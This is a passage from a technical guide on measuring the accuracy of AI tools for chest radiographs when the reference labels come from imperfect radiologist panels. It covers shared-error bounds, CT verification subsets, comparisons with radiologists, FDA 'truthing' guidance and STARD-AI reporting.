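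*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) drops the independence assumption and calculates a range instead of a single value. The method still requires the panel's error rates. In the worked example, the tool flagged 71.2 of the images with positive labels. At most 6.5 of those labels were false, so the tool found at least 64.7 of the 100 findings. If none of them were false and the tool also flagged all 21.6 findings that the panel missed, it found 92.8. The tool's true sensitivity is therefore between 65% and 93%.

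Investigators rarely know the panel's error rates exactly, and can repeat the calculation for several plausible values. This sensitivity analysis uses the worked example and keeps the panel's sensitivity at 78.4%:

| Assumed specificity of the panel | Tool's sensitivity if errors are independent | Possible range if errors may be shared |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 66–87% |
| 99.3% | 90% | 65–93% |
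| 98.5% | 98% | 63–100% |
| 98% | 104% (impossible) | 62–100% |

Changing the assumed specificity by less than two percentage points moves the independent estimate from 84% to an impossible value. To use this estimate, investigators would have to know the panel's specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point, which would require testing the panel on many hundreds of images without the finding. In Huh and colleagues' study, majority vote produced no false positives on 50 normal radiographs, but a panel with a true specificity of 95% could give the same result.

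The standard's error rates can't be estimated from how well its readers agree with each other. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* derives a correction from kappa for studies in which both the test and the standard depend on experts' interpretations. But kappa is high when readers make the same mistakes, and those mistakes matter most in a standard based on several readers.

Obradović shows that an extra assumption can narrow the range. Investigators might assume that the tool is more likely than not to miss a finding that the panel misses. This would lower the upper limit in the worked example from 93% to 82%. The assumption would have been slightly wrong for Huh and colleagues' tool, which flagged about 9 of the 16 cancers that the majority vote missed, although it sounds reasonable for chest radiographs. Without the assumption, the range for that tool is 64% to about 83%, which contains the true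 sensitivity and excludes the apparent one. Calculating this range required knowing the panel's performance against pathology.

For latent class models that allow for shared errors, the FDA guidance recommends reporting results for a range of models and assumptions.

### Checking a sample by CT

Applying a better standard to some of the patients can replace assumptions about the panel's errors. The FDA guidance suggests using the tool and the panel on everyone and the better standard on a subset. The subset can be random, or it can include every case on which the tool and the panel disagree plus a random sample of those on which they agree. The agreed cases are essential because the FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements.

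In the worked example, the investigators could arrange a CT for the 194 people whom either the tool or the panel marked as positive, and for a random 200 of the 806 whom neither marked. The first group would contain about 98 findings, of which the tool flagged 90. Each finding in the random sample would count as about four, because the sample includes only about a quarter of the 806. The tool's estimated sensitivity would be 92% if the 200 scans showed no findings, 88% if they showed one, and 85% if they showed two.

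The estimate jumps like this because it depends on a few rare misses. Even if all 200 scans were clear, up to about 1.5% of the 806 people could have the finding, which would mean 12 missed findings and a sensitivity of 82%. The investigators would have learned a great deal from 394 scans instead of 1,000, but they would still need to scan more people with two negative results to claim a sensitivity above 85%.

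The people who have a CT must be a random sample of their group, because using those who already had one would bring back verification bias. CT is also a suitable check only if it can establish the target condition, so it would not work if the target condition were a shadow being visible on the radiograph.

Investigators can still use the panel's labels for the people who were not scanned. Prediction-powered inference, a method that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes, combines a few expensive labels with many cheap ones. For an image $i$, let $z_i$ be 1 if the tool is right according to CT, and let $g_i$ be 1 if the tool agrees with the panel. With bars for averages, the tool's estimated overall accuracy is

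$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{unscanned}} + \left(\bar z_{\text{scanned}} - \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{scanned}}\right)$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets how heavily the estimate relies on the panel. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and 200 randomly chosen people out of 1,000 have a CT. Among those 200, the tool is right 90% of the time but agrees with the panel 88% of the time, so agreement with the panel understates accuracy by 2 points. Among the other 800, the tool agrees with the panel 87.5% of the time. Adding the 2 points gives an estimated accuracy of 89.5%.

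For any fixed $\lambda$, this estimate is unbiased even if the panel's labels are biased or contain shared errors, because the scanned group measures the bias. In the worked example, the margin of error would be about 3.2 points, compared with 4.2 points from the 200 scans alone. Reaching the same precision without the panel would take about 330 scans.

The gain is smaller or absent when there are few scans or the panel is poor. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a version of the method that chooses $\lambda$ from the data does worse than using the expensive labels alone unless the cheap and expensive labels are sufficiently correlated. For normally distributed data and $n$ expensive labels, the correlation has to be at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This is 0.07 for 200 scans, which most panels would reach, but 0.24 for 20. Yes-or-no labels are not normally distributed,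 so these numbers are only a guide.

The worked example also estimates overall accuracy, which is not very informative about a rare finding. A random 200 people would include only about 20 with the finding, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity. Scanning more of the people whom the tool or the panel marked as positive helps, as long as the calculation weights each group by its true size. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes how to choose which cases get an expensive label. It includes a trial on CheXpert radiographs with an enlarged heart as the finding, though the trial treated the dataset's own labels as the truth. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for deciding how many expensive labels to collect, which can take the cheap labels' expected sensitivity and specificity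 as inputs. A pilot in which the panel reads some images with known CT results could provide both numbers.

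## Comparing the tool with radiologists or other tools when the panel is divided

Many validation studies claim that a tool matches radiologists or beats a competing tool. Even when a study scores everyone against the same labels, errors in those labels favor anyone who helped to make them. On images that split the panel almost evenly, a good reader may also score barely better than a poor one.

### Keeping comparison readers off the panel

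A radiologist on the panel helps set the labels they are later scored against. In the three-reader example, where each reader has a sensitivity of 70%, the majority vote catches 78.4% of the findings, 34.3% unanimously and 44.1% by two votes to one. Each member is in the majority in two-thirds of those split votes, which is 29.4% of the findings. The member therefore matches the majority on (34.3 + 29.4)/78.4, or 81%, of the diseased images that the majority calls positive. An equally good radiologist outside the panel marks only 70% of them. On a panel of five, the member's figure would be 77%.

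This advantage can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose that 10% of the images show the finding, and that a tool has a sensitivity of 75%, the same specificity as the radiologists (95%) and independent errors.

| | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity against the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist on the panel | 70% | 80% |
| Radiologist outside the panel | 70% | 65% |
| Tool | 75% | 70% |

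The tool is better than both radiologists but appears about 11 points worse than the one on the panel.

*Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018), an early study of the tool CheXNeXt, used different readers to set the reference standard and to compare with the tool. The majority vote of three cardiothoracic radiologists set the standard for 420 images. Six other board-certified radiologists and three senior residents read the same images for comparison. Of 14 findings, the tool had a significantly higher AUC than these nine readers for atelectasis and a significantly lower one for an enlarged heart, emphysema and hiatal hernia. The other ten differences were not significant, but this does not show that the tool and the radiologists were equally good. For pneumonia, for example, the interval for the difference in AUC ran from 0.087 in the radiologists'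 favor to 0.125 in the tool's.

The same group's earlier study, *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), had no separate panel. Four radiologists and the tool labeled 420 images for pneumonia, and the researchers scored each of the five against the other four, one at a time. The radiologists were therefore partly graded against the tool. The measure was F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct:

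$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true positives}}{2 \times \text{true positives} + \text{false positives} + \text{false negatives}}$$

The tool's average F1 score was 0.435 and the radiologists' was 0.387, and the paper concluded that the tool outperformed radiologists. F1 is the same whichever of two readers serves as the standard, so these averages imply that the radiologists scored only about 0.37 against each other. Including the tool's labels as a standard raised the radiologists' average because they agreed with the tool more than with their colleagues. A tool that has learned the typical radiologist's habits could achieve this agreement without being more accurate about pneumonia.

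If there are too few readers to form two groups, investigators can leave out one reader at a time and score both that reader and the tool against the rest. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) did this with three dermatologists and 78 cases. It also limited the model to as many diagnoses as the left-out dermatologist listed, since a longer list is more likely to include the correct one. For a yes-or-no finding, three readers are barely enough, because the remaining two often disagree and a tie gives no label. Dropping the ties would remove many of the hardest images.

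Comparison readers can also influence the standard without voting. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* compared how well two tools and two radiologists detected lung nodules on CT scans. One of the two radiologists who set the standard saw what all four had detected. This made a nodule more likely to enter the standard if any of the four had found it than if they had all missed it, which probably raised the measured sensitivity of all four.

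### Results by level of panel agreement

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, compared how often radiologists matched the reference standard when the panel was unanimous and when it was divided. They used 500 CheXpert radiographs that five radiologists had labeled independently, with the majority vote as the standard. Three other radiologists had read the same images. Across nine findings, these three matched the standard on about 95% of images when the panel was unanimous, but on only 63% when it had split three to two.

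Elangovan and colleagues also tested general-purpose AI models, asking each whether the patient had a given condition. The table compares Gemini 3 with the average of the three outside radiologists. Support devices include tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding and panel vote | Images | Positive | F1: radiologists, Gemini 3 | Accuracy: radiologists, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, 3–2 | 142 | 51% | 0.64, 0.67 | 66%, 63% |
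| Enlarged heart, 4–1 | 196 | 37% | 0.71, 0.69 | 79%, 72% |
| Enlarged heart, 5–0 | 162 | 4% | 0.70, 0.35 | 98%, 91% |
| Enlarged heart, all | 500 | 30% | 0.68, 0.66 | 81%, 75% |
| Support devices, 3–2 | 50 | 58% | 0.72, 0.75 | 67%, 62% |
| Support devices, 4–1 | 105 | 71% | 0.93, 0.86 | 90%, 77% |
| Support devices, 5–0 | 345 | 46% | 0.98, 0.76 | 98%, 72% |
| Support devices, all | 500 | 52% | 0.93, 0.78 | 93%, 72% |

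For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by only 0.02 in overall F1 but by 0.35 on the unanimous images. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that a divided panel can make a weak model look like an expert. (Developers have since released newer models, so these scores don't describe what the best current models can do.)

They explain the pattern with a simple probability model. Let $p$ be the share of the panel that voted for the majority label, so $p$ is 0.6 for a three-to-two split. The model assumes that another expert chooses the majority label with the same probability, like a toss of a biased coin. If $m$ is the share of images with a positive majority label, then

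$$\text{expected accuracy} = p, \qquad \text{expected } F_1 = \frac{2mp}{2mp + 1 - p}$$

On images that split the panel three to two, an expert should therefore match the standard 60% of the time and a random guesser 50%. Telling the two apart reliably takes a few hundred such images. On unanimous images, the expert should almost always match the standard, while the guesser still matches it 50% of the time.

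The prediction of 60% is close to the observed 63%. The fit on unanimous images is less impressive, because the formula gives an accuracy of 100% there and Elangovan and colleagues substituted 97%. The choice of 97% has a large effect on the expected F1 when positives are rare. For an enlarged heart, it gives an expected F1 of 0.71, almost exactly the radiologists' 0.70, but 99% would have given 0.88.

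The model also assumes that an expert is equally likely to depart from the majority on positive and negative images, which may not hold for a tool with a different threshold. The panel split three to two on consolidation in 81 images, and the majority label was positive in only 27% of them. A tool that never reported consolidation would have matched the standard on the other 73%, compared with 66% for the outside radiologists. On the images that split the panel on edema, Gemini 3 matched the standard 75% of the time and the radiologists 60%. So a tool and the radiologists can score considerably differently even when the panel is divided, although the difference may reflect a stricter threshold rather than skill.

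The gap of 0.35 for an enlarged heart is uncertain because the unanimous group contains only about six positive images. The published figures imply that Gemini 3 found four of the six and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 156. Finding one more positive would have raised its F1 from 0.35 to 0.42. Accuracy is less sensitive to a few positives, and its gap was 7 points on the unanimous images and 6 points overall, so looking at the unanimous images separately added very little. Support devices are a more reliable example, with about 158 positives among the unanimous images. Their accuracy gap was 26 points on the unanimous images and 5 points on the three-to-two splits. But because most of the images were unanimous, the overall gap of 21 points was already enough to show the weakness clearly.

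Unanimous images are also easier. About 151 of the 500 radiographs had a positive majority label for an enlarged heart, and only six of those labels were unanimous. A comparison restricted to unanimous images therefore mostly tests whether a tool avoids labeling clearly normal hearts as enlarged. Unanimous labels can still be wrong, as the missed lung cancers in Huh and colleagues' study showed.

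A dermatology study partly supports the general pattern. Rikhye and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, report how often the first three suggestions included the right condition. In one dataset, dermatologists led the AI by 92% to 82% when the panel was unanimous. The two were level at 75% when two of the three panel members agreed, and nearly level when all three disagreed. In the other dataset, the dermatologists' lead shrank from 23 percentage points to about 11.

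Reporting results by level of panel agreement is useful as long as the study also gives the overall result. The study needs to report the number of positive and negative images at each level, and sensitivity and specificity are more informative than F1 or accuracy alone. The overall result is a poor basis for calling a tool equivalent to radiologists if the tool matches them only on images that divide the panel. If the tool does worse than radiologists only on those images, the labels may be too unreliable to show whether the tool or the radiologists are right.

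### Including the panel in the confidence interval

A confidence interval usually describes how much the result would vary with different patients. A different panel would also have produced different labels. In Duggan and colleagues' experiment, even the majority votes of two panels frequently differed.

Suppose a tool leads the comparison readers by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points from the choice of patients. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 8.9. If results also vary between panels with a standard deviation of 2 points, the combined standard error is $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$ and the interval runs from −0.5 to 10.5, so the lead is no longer statistically significant. Adding images would reduce only the uncertainty from the choice of patients.

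The CheXNeXt confidence intervals accounted only for variation from sampling images. Rajpurkar and colleagues used the bootstrap, drawing a new set of images from the original set, with replacement, and recalculating the result 10,000 times. They kept the same panel throughout. The tool's lead for atelectasis was 0.053, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.101. Allowing for even a little variation between panels could have made that result nonsignificant.

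To account for variation among readers, each bootstrap round can resample the images, panel members and comparison readers, rebuild the labels, and recalculate the difference between the tool and the comparison readers. The middle 95% of these differences gives the 95% confidence interval. Within each round, the tool and the comparison readers must be scored on the same images and labels, because much of the label error affects both and partly cancels out in the difference.

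Bootstrapping the readers works badly with a panel of three. In 78% of the draws, the same reader fills at least two of the three places and so decides every label. The bootstrap therefore mostly tests single-reader standards, which are worse than the one the study used. With five readers, one person holds a majority in 29% of the draws. If the pool is larger, a better option is to form every possible panel of three, as Huh and colleagues did with their ten experts, and report how the comparison varies across them. With only three readers, it is more honest to show the result under each reader's labels separately and say that the interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of panel.

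### Repeating the comparison under other voting rules

*Gold standards and expert panels* (Miller, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2004) tested whether the choice of panel and voting rule could change which of two methods appears better. Fifteen readers looked for lung nodules in 90 CT cases, with and without computer-aided detection software. Three experienced panelists decided which nodules were "actionable", and the main analysis required all three to agree. Miller and colleagues then repeated the analysis under other definitions and built new panels by drawing one, two or three panelists at random.

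The definition changed the measured performance of each method, but by similar amounts, so the comparison between them changed little. The worked example shows why this can happen. It compares the tool, which has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, with an outside radiologist who is as good as each panel member.

| Rule for the panel of three | Tool's apparent sensitivity | Radiologist's apparent sensitivity | Difference |
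|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 84% | 65% | 19 points |
| Any-reader rule | 44% | 33% | 11 points |
| Unanimity | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

The tool leads under every rule, though the any-reader rule nearly halves its lead. The ranking is less certain if one side shares more of the panel's errors than the other. Miller and colleagues compared the same readers with and without software, so the two sides' errors may have been unusually similar.

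Agreement between voting rules is also limited evidence, because all the rules use the same readers. Repeating an analysis under several rules can show that a result depends on the choice of rule, but errors that the whole panel makes will affect the analysis under every rule.

### Scoring against a range of plausible labels

Instead of choosing one label per image, investigators can score the tool against many sets of labels that the panel's answers make plausible. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, developed this approach on photographs of skin conditions. Dermatologists had given ranked lists of possible diagnoses, chosen from 419 conditions. The method works as follows:

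1. A statistical model uses the dermatologists' lists to generate a plausible set of probabilities for the diagnoses of each image.
2. The most probable diagnosis in that set becomes the label.
3. The AI model gets a score against these labels.
4. The procedure repeats 1,000 times, giving an average score and a spread.

For one lesion, the leading candidates were hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One AI model's three suggestions included hemangioma but not melanoma, and they contained the drawn label in 70% of the draws. Another model suggested both, and its suggestions contained the label in every draw. The two models would have scored the same if hemangioma had been the single fixed label.

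The top diagnosis changed noticeably between draws in at least a quarter of the images. Overall accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favorable sets of labels. Stutz and colleagues conclude that the usual evaluation overestimates performance.

The results depend on how much the investigators trust the dermatologists, which is an adjustable setting in the method. They also depend on the statistical model. A second model lowered the score for the lesion above from 70% to 52%. Both models assume that the dermatologists err independently, so neither can account for a diagnosis they all missed.

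A lower score under this method also doesn't prove that the ordinary score was too high. A simple version for a yes-or-no finding would draw each label at random using the latent class probabilities from the three-reader example, such as 87% for an image with two positive votes. Against these labels, the tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would score about 70%, compared with 84% against the majority vote. A good tool's answer is evidence about the true label, but the random draws are made without using it, so they add errors that the tool doesn't share. Stutz and colleagues draw labels differently, but also without using the AI model's answer. The spread in scores between draws and any change in the tools' ranking are more informative than the average score.

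Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, avoid random draws by using the share of positive votes as the label, so that a disputed image counts as partly positive and partly negative, as in the Dawid–Skene calculation. If the images are in descending order of the tool's score and $p_i$ is the share of positive votes for image $i$, their version of the AUC is

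$$\text{soft AUC} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i} p_j(1-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i \,\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

This measure equals the ordinary AUC when all the votes are unanimous. If some are split, even a tool that ranks the images in the same order as the panel's votes scores below 1, so the measure is suitable only for comparing tools on the same images.

Lionetti and colleagues compared four image-recognition networks on two public sets of chest radiographs, VinDr and CheXpert. The ordinary and soft AUCs usually gave similar results, but for pneumothorax in VinDr the squared correlation between them was only 0.47, and for several findings they ranked different networks first. Each correlation rests on just four networks, so the exact values mean little. The soft measures' rankings also changed less when the researchers resampled the readers' labels, which is a better argument for using them.

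### Testing whether the tool can stand in for a reader

Investigators can also drop the reference standard and ask whether replacing a radiologist with the tool would change how often two readings agree. This is a test of interchangeability, which the statistician Nancy Obuchowski and two colleagues set out for imaging methods in *Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests* (Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen, 2014). For a yes-or-no finding, the test calculates

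$$\gamma = P(\text{two radiologists agree}) - P(\text{the tool and a radiologist agree})$$

If two radiologists agree on 90% of images and the tool agrees with a radiologist on 88%, then $\gamma$ is the difference, 2 percentage points. Investigators set the largest acceptable value in advance, and the tool passes if the whole confidence interval for $\gamma$ lies below it. For several readers, *Design and Analysis Methods for Trials with AI-Based Diagnostic Devices* estimates agreement between radiologists as the average over all pairs, and the tool's agreement with a radiologist as the average over all radiologists.

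A method can agree with an expert most of the time and still fail the test. In one of the 2014 paper's examples, a semiautomated method for sizing replacement heart valves agreed with an expert's manual measurements 87.6% of the time, but the expert's own repeated measurements gave the same size in 94.5% of patients. Switching methods would increase disagreement by about 7 percentage points, with an interval from 1.7 to 12.2.

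For measurements such as the cardiothoracic ratio, $\gamma$ compares average squared differences instead. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort*, for example, used this approach to compare AI software with three physicians reading radiographs of children's hands.

Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, recommend testing for interchangeability when no suitable reference standard exists. But this test can't detect errors that all the readers share. If radiologists always miss a finding in 20 of 1,000 images, a tool that detects those findings will agree with radiologists on 2 percentage points fewer images than an otherwise identical tool that misses them, so the better tool could fail the test.

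Overall agreement is also a poor criterion for a rare finding. This table uses the radiologists and the prevalence of 10% from the three-reader example:

| Compared with one radiologist | Overall agreement | Agreement on images the radiologist marked | Agreement on images the radiologist left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 87.3% | 44.6% | 92.8% |
| Tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity | 84.0% | 58.7% | 87.3% |
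| Tool that never flags anything | 88.5% | 0% | 100% |

A tool that never flags anything would pass the test on overall agreement, while a useful one could fail, so investigators need to set separate limits for marked and unmarked images. Omoumi and Obuchowski likewise require both the frequency and the types of disagreement to be similar.

The test is also easier to pass when the radiologists agree less with one another. Single readers in Duggan and colleagues' experiment barely agreed beyond chance on nodules, so a tool could pass for nodules while agreeing with radiologists just as poorly.

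Omoumi and Obuchowski add that a new method must be interchangeable for every kind of information the old one provides. A tool shown to be interchangeable with radiologists for pneumothorax and consolidation still can't replace a radiologist who would also have noticed a broken rib.

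## Writing the protocol and reporting the standard

Investigators should write down these choices before running the tool on the test images, so that they cannot pick whichever definition or voting rule suits the results.

### The order of the decisions

1. State the tool's claim, and from it derive the target condition and the unit of judgment for each finding.
2. Define each finding, including when a reader may answer "uncertain".
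3. Decide where the images will come from and how many each finding needs.
4. Choose the readers, and try out the definitions on pilot images that will not be in the test set.
5. Decide what the readers may see.
6. Choose the combining rule, and a fallback for images that remain in dispute.
7. Plan the checks on the labels and the analysis, including the tool's cut-off and the method for confidence intervals.
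8. Date the document, collect the labels and lock them. Only then run the tool.

Running the tool after the panel has finished reading is the easiest way to hide its output from the panel, because the output doesn't exist yet while they read. In a hospital that already uses the tool, somebody has to remove its marks and scores from the images before the panel sees them.

The pilot will often show that a definition is ambiguous, and fixing it then does no harm. Readers may also find a gap halfway through the test set, such as a definition of pneumothorax that doesn't cover one already drained. The investigators can still amend the protocol if nobody has run the tool yet, but they should record the date and reason and have the readers reread the affected images.

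### A worked protocol for three findings

Suppose a developer claims that a tool marks pneumothorax, lung nodules, and moderate or severe pulmonary edema on frontal radiographs of adults in emergency departments. The claim is about visible signs, so the readers see only the frontal image.

The investigators collect 1,000 radiographs from three hospitals that supplied no training images. Because pneumothorax and nodules are uncommon, the investigators search the original reports for extra cases and then discard the reports' labels. The FDA accepts this kind of enrichment in its guidance for developers of detection software, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), but advises against choosing cases based on how the tool performs on them.

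The panel consists of three thoracic radiologists who trained in different places. None of them labeled the tool's training images, and none will be compared with the tool.

| Finding | Definition | Readers | Context | Combining rule | Fallback | Planned checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | A visible edge of the lung with no lung markings beyond it, of any size | The panel of three | Frontal image only | Independent reads, then up to two anonymous rounds of discussion | Majority vote | Score the tool again under the any-reader rule. Report small ones separately |
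| Edema | Moderate or severe, according to the written grades | The panel of three | Frontal image only | Independent grades, then up to two rounds if readers fall on different sides of the cut-off | Median grade | Score the tool again with mild edema as positive |
| Nodule | A rounded opacity in the lung, 6–30 mm across, outlined by the reader | The panel of three | Frontal image only | Majority vote on each location, without discussion | "Uncertain", kept as a separate class | Compare with CT where the patient had one within a month |

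Readers discuss pneumothorax because it is rare in this set. A team whose pilot readers almost never falsely marked a pneumothorax could use the any-reader rule instead and avoid the extra reads. Readers do not discuss nodules, because discussion did not make panels more consistent in Duggan and colleagues' experiment. If one reader answers "uncertain" and the other two disagree about any finding, the image gets the label "uncertain".

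Developers also set size limits for nodules in their claims. For example, the FDA cleared the detection tool VisiRad XR for nodules and masses of 6 to 60 mm. If the protocol sets no lower limit, readers have to decide for themselves whether a 3 mm dot counts.

The protocol also needs two location rules for nodules. The first defines when two readers have marked the same nodule, for instance when their outlines overlap by at least half. The second defines when the tool has found a nodule, for instance when the center of the tool's mark lies inside the panel's outline.

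For all three findings, the investigators keep every reader's first answer and report how often each pair of readers agreed before any discussion. A second panel of three then repeats the whole procedure on 100 of the images, half of them disputed. The investigators report the comparison with CT in a separate results table because patients who had a CT are not a random sample of the 1,000.

### Counting the reads

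With $N$ images, $r$ readers, a share $d$ of images in dispute and $k$ rounds of discussion by all the readers, the first panel makes at most

$$\text{reads} = N r (1 + d k)$$

If 20% of the images go to two rounds of discussion, the total is $1{,}000 \times 3 \times (1 + 0.2 \times 2) = 4{,}200$ reads, with 3,000 for the first independent reads and 1,200 for discussion. At two minutes per read, this takes 140 hours, or about 47 hours for each radiologist. If the readers settle half of the disputed images in the first round, the total falls to 3,900 reads. The second panel can add as many as 900 more, at up to nine reads for each of its 100 images.

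The share of images in dispute is the hardest number to guess. The three invented readers in the voting example disagreed about a single finding on about 19% of images. If they disagreed that often on both pneumothorax and edema, and the disagreements were unrelated, about 35% of images would need discussion and the first panel would make about 5,100 reads. A pilot gives a better estimate and may show that defining the findings more clearly would save more reads than shortening the discussion.

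The 1,200 discussion reads could instead provide three independent reads of each of 400 more images. That would be better if the main problem is a wide confidence interval from too few positive images, but more images do not help if the readers disagree about what counts as edema.

One set of labels can also serve several tools. In *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy*, Carey describes a test of nine tools on the same 394 radiographs. Two radiologists labeled the images, and a third settled their disagreements. Reusing images to test new versions of one tool is riskier, because developers can gradually tune the tool to the test set. The FDA discourages this reuse, and recommends that developers who do reuse images limit how often they use each case, withhold case-level results from the people who build the tool, and log all access to the data.

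### What the FDA recommends for "truthing"

The FDA calls the process of setting a reference standard "truthing" and the clinicians who do it "truthers". In the 2022 guidance, the agency recommends that developers explain why they chose their process. They should also state whether it relies on another device, an established clinical determination such as a biopsy, follow-up imaging, some other follow-up examination, or clinicians' interpretation. Developers who use clinicians should describe:

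- how many there were, with their qualifications and experience
- the instructions they received, and any specific criteria they applied
- all the clinical information they used
- how the developer combined their interpretations and handled inconsistencies between them

The readers who set the reference standard should not also be readers in the study that tests the device. The developer should specify in the statistical analysis plan how the standard will be set, and can ask the FDA to review the protocol before the study starts.

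The FDA also recommends confidence intervals that account for variability in the readers, the cases and, "when appropriate", the truth. It does not define when to account for variability in the truth or prescribe a method. Accounting for it seems clearly appropriate when a panel disagrees on a fifth of the images.

The guidance does not set a minimum number of truthers, recommend a voting rule or require a particular level of agreement. A developer could follow every recommendation with only one truther, provided the submission described that person fully. The recommendations are not binding, but the regulation for this class of device does require developers to describe the test methods they specified in advance.

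The guidance covers computer-assisted detection (CADe), meaning software that marks part of an image or otherwise directs a clinician's attention to it. It excludes software in the separate regulatory classes for diagnosis, for combined detection and diagnosis, and for triage, which moves suspicious examinations up the worklist. The guidance can therefore cover a pneumothorax algorithm that draws a box on the image, but not the same algorithm if it only reorders the worklist. The guidance is confusing about combined systems, because the FDA applies it to their detection part but excludes devices classified as combined detection and diagnosis. The FDA tells developers of excluded devices to contact the agency.

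### Later FDA documents

No later document has replaced these recommendations, but draft guidance that the FDA published in January 2025 would extend them. It applies to AI-enabled devices in general, not only CADe, and cites the 2022 guidance as an example of how to handle a reference standard. Under the draft, developers would also describe the uncertainty in the standard and their plan for equivocal or missing results. If clinicians set the labels, developers would describe the blinding, assess variation between clinicians and between repeat readings by the same clinician, and judge whether that variation is within commonly accepted limits for the task.

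The draft also recommends that data annotators work without knowing each other's decisions. The worked protocol follows this in the first reads but not during discussion, which is another reason to keep the first answers.

The draft was not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing it is among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

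Developers will still have to send the FDA their evidence before they sell most of these tools. In April 2026, the agency refused to exempt certain detection, diagnosis and triage software from premarket review, citing variable performance and the risk of false results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Harrison.ai had petitioned for the exemption, and Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency's reply that a company with one clearance may not be proficient in the processes a future device needs. For generative AI, which includes tools that draft reports, the FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 that sets no requirements but invites comments on premarket evaluation, among other topics.

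### Reporting under STARD-AI

Journal articles have a separate checklist. In *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) extended the STARD 2015 checklist with 18 new or modified items, after a consensus process with more than 240 participants. They ask authors to describe their dataset practices, the AI tool and how they evaluated it, and how they considered algorithmic bias and fairness.

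STARD 2015 sets the basic requirements for reporting a reference standard. Authors should describe the standard in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and explain why they chose it over any alternatives. They should define its categories or cut-offs and say which were fixed in advance and which were chosen later. They should also report whether the people applying the standard knew the clinical information or the tool's results, and how they handled indeterminate results. Repeating a panel's work requires knowing the number of readers, the definitions and the rule for combining their readings, so the paper should include these details even where no STARD item lists them.

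The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* recommends the checklist's introduction and methods items for writing protocols too. It warns against using STARD to judge a study's quality and points to appraisal tools such as QUADAS-2 for that purpose. Reporting in full how a single hurried reader labelled the radiographs does not make the labels more accurate.

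A checklist also works only if authors follow it. *Radiology* made STARD mandatory, and *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compared articles in the journal from before and after. The share that stated the study's objectives and hypotheses rose from 12 of 39 articles in 2015 to 16 of 27 in 2019, but 11 still did not. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of AI checklists, notes that STARD-AI is longer than STARD and lacks detailed instructions for authors. It may therefore be harder to follow.

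### What clearance summaries leave out

When the FDA clears a device, it publishes a summary that the company wrote. These summaries are often the most detailed public account of how a commercial tool performed, but they can give very little detail about the reference standard.

The FDA cleared ChestView US, a detection tool from Gleamer that draws boxes around four kinds of abnormality, in February 2025. In July 2026 it cleared CXRDetectAI, a triage tool from NeurocareAI for pleural effusion and pneumothorax. Of the two, only ChestView US falls within the 2022 guidance.

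| | CXRDetectAI | ChestView US |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the tool alone | 839 radiographs | 3,884 cases |
| Who set the labels for it | "three US board certified Radiologists" | Not described |
| Study of readers with and without the tool | None | 240 cases, labeled by "a panel of U.S. board-certified radiologists" |
| Combining rule | Not stated | Not stated |
| What the panel saw | Not stated | Not stated |
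| Agreement within the panel | Not stated | Not stated |

The full submissions may contain all of this, and the FDA's reviewers may have examined it, but a hospital deciding whether to buy one of the tools has only the summary.

The missing combining rule could matter a good deal. CXRDetectAI's sensitivity for pneumothorax was 97.4%, with a confidence interval from 94.0% to 99.1%. The percentages imply that it flagged 185 of 190 positive radiographs and 21 of 649 negative ones. If another rule had turned 20 of the negatives into positives, and the tool had flagged 10 of those 20, its sensitivity would have been 195/210, or 92.9%. This is below the published interval, which covers only the variation from sampling images.

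Agreement figures would also help explain the tool's weaker results. For pleural effusion, its specificity was 93.8% overall but 81.4% on radiographs that also showed atelectasis and about 75% on those with medical devices. NeurocareAI attributes the drops to shadows that resemble an effusion. Radiologists interpret the same shadows, so some of the false positives could be effusions that the panel missed. If the three radiologists disagreed more often on these images, errors in their labels would be a plausible reason for part of the lower specificity.

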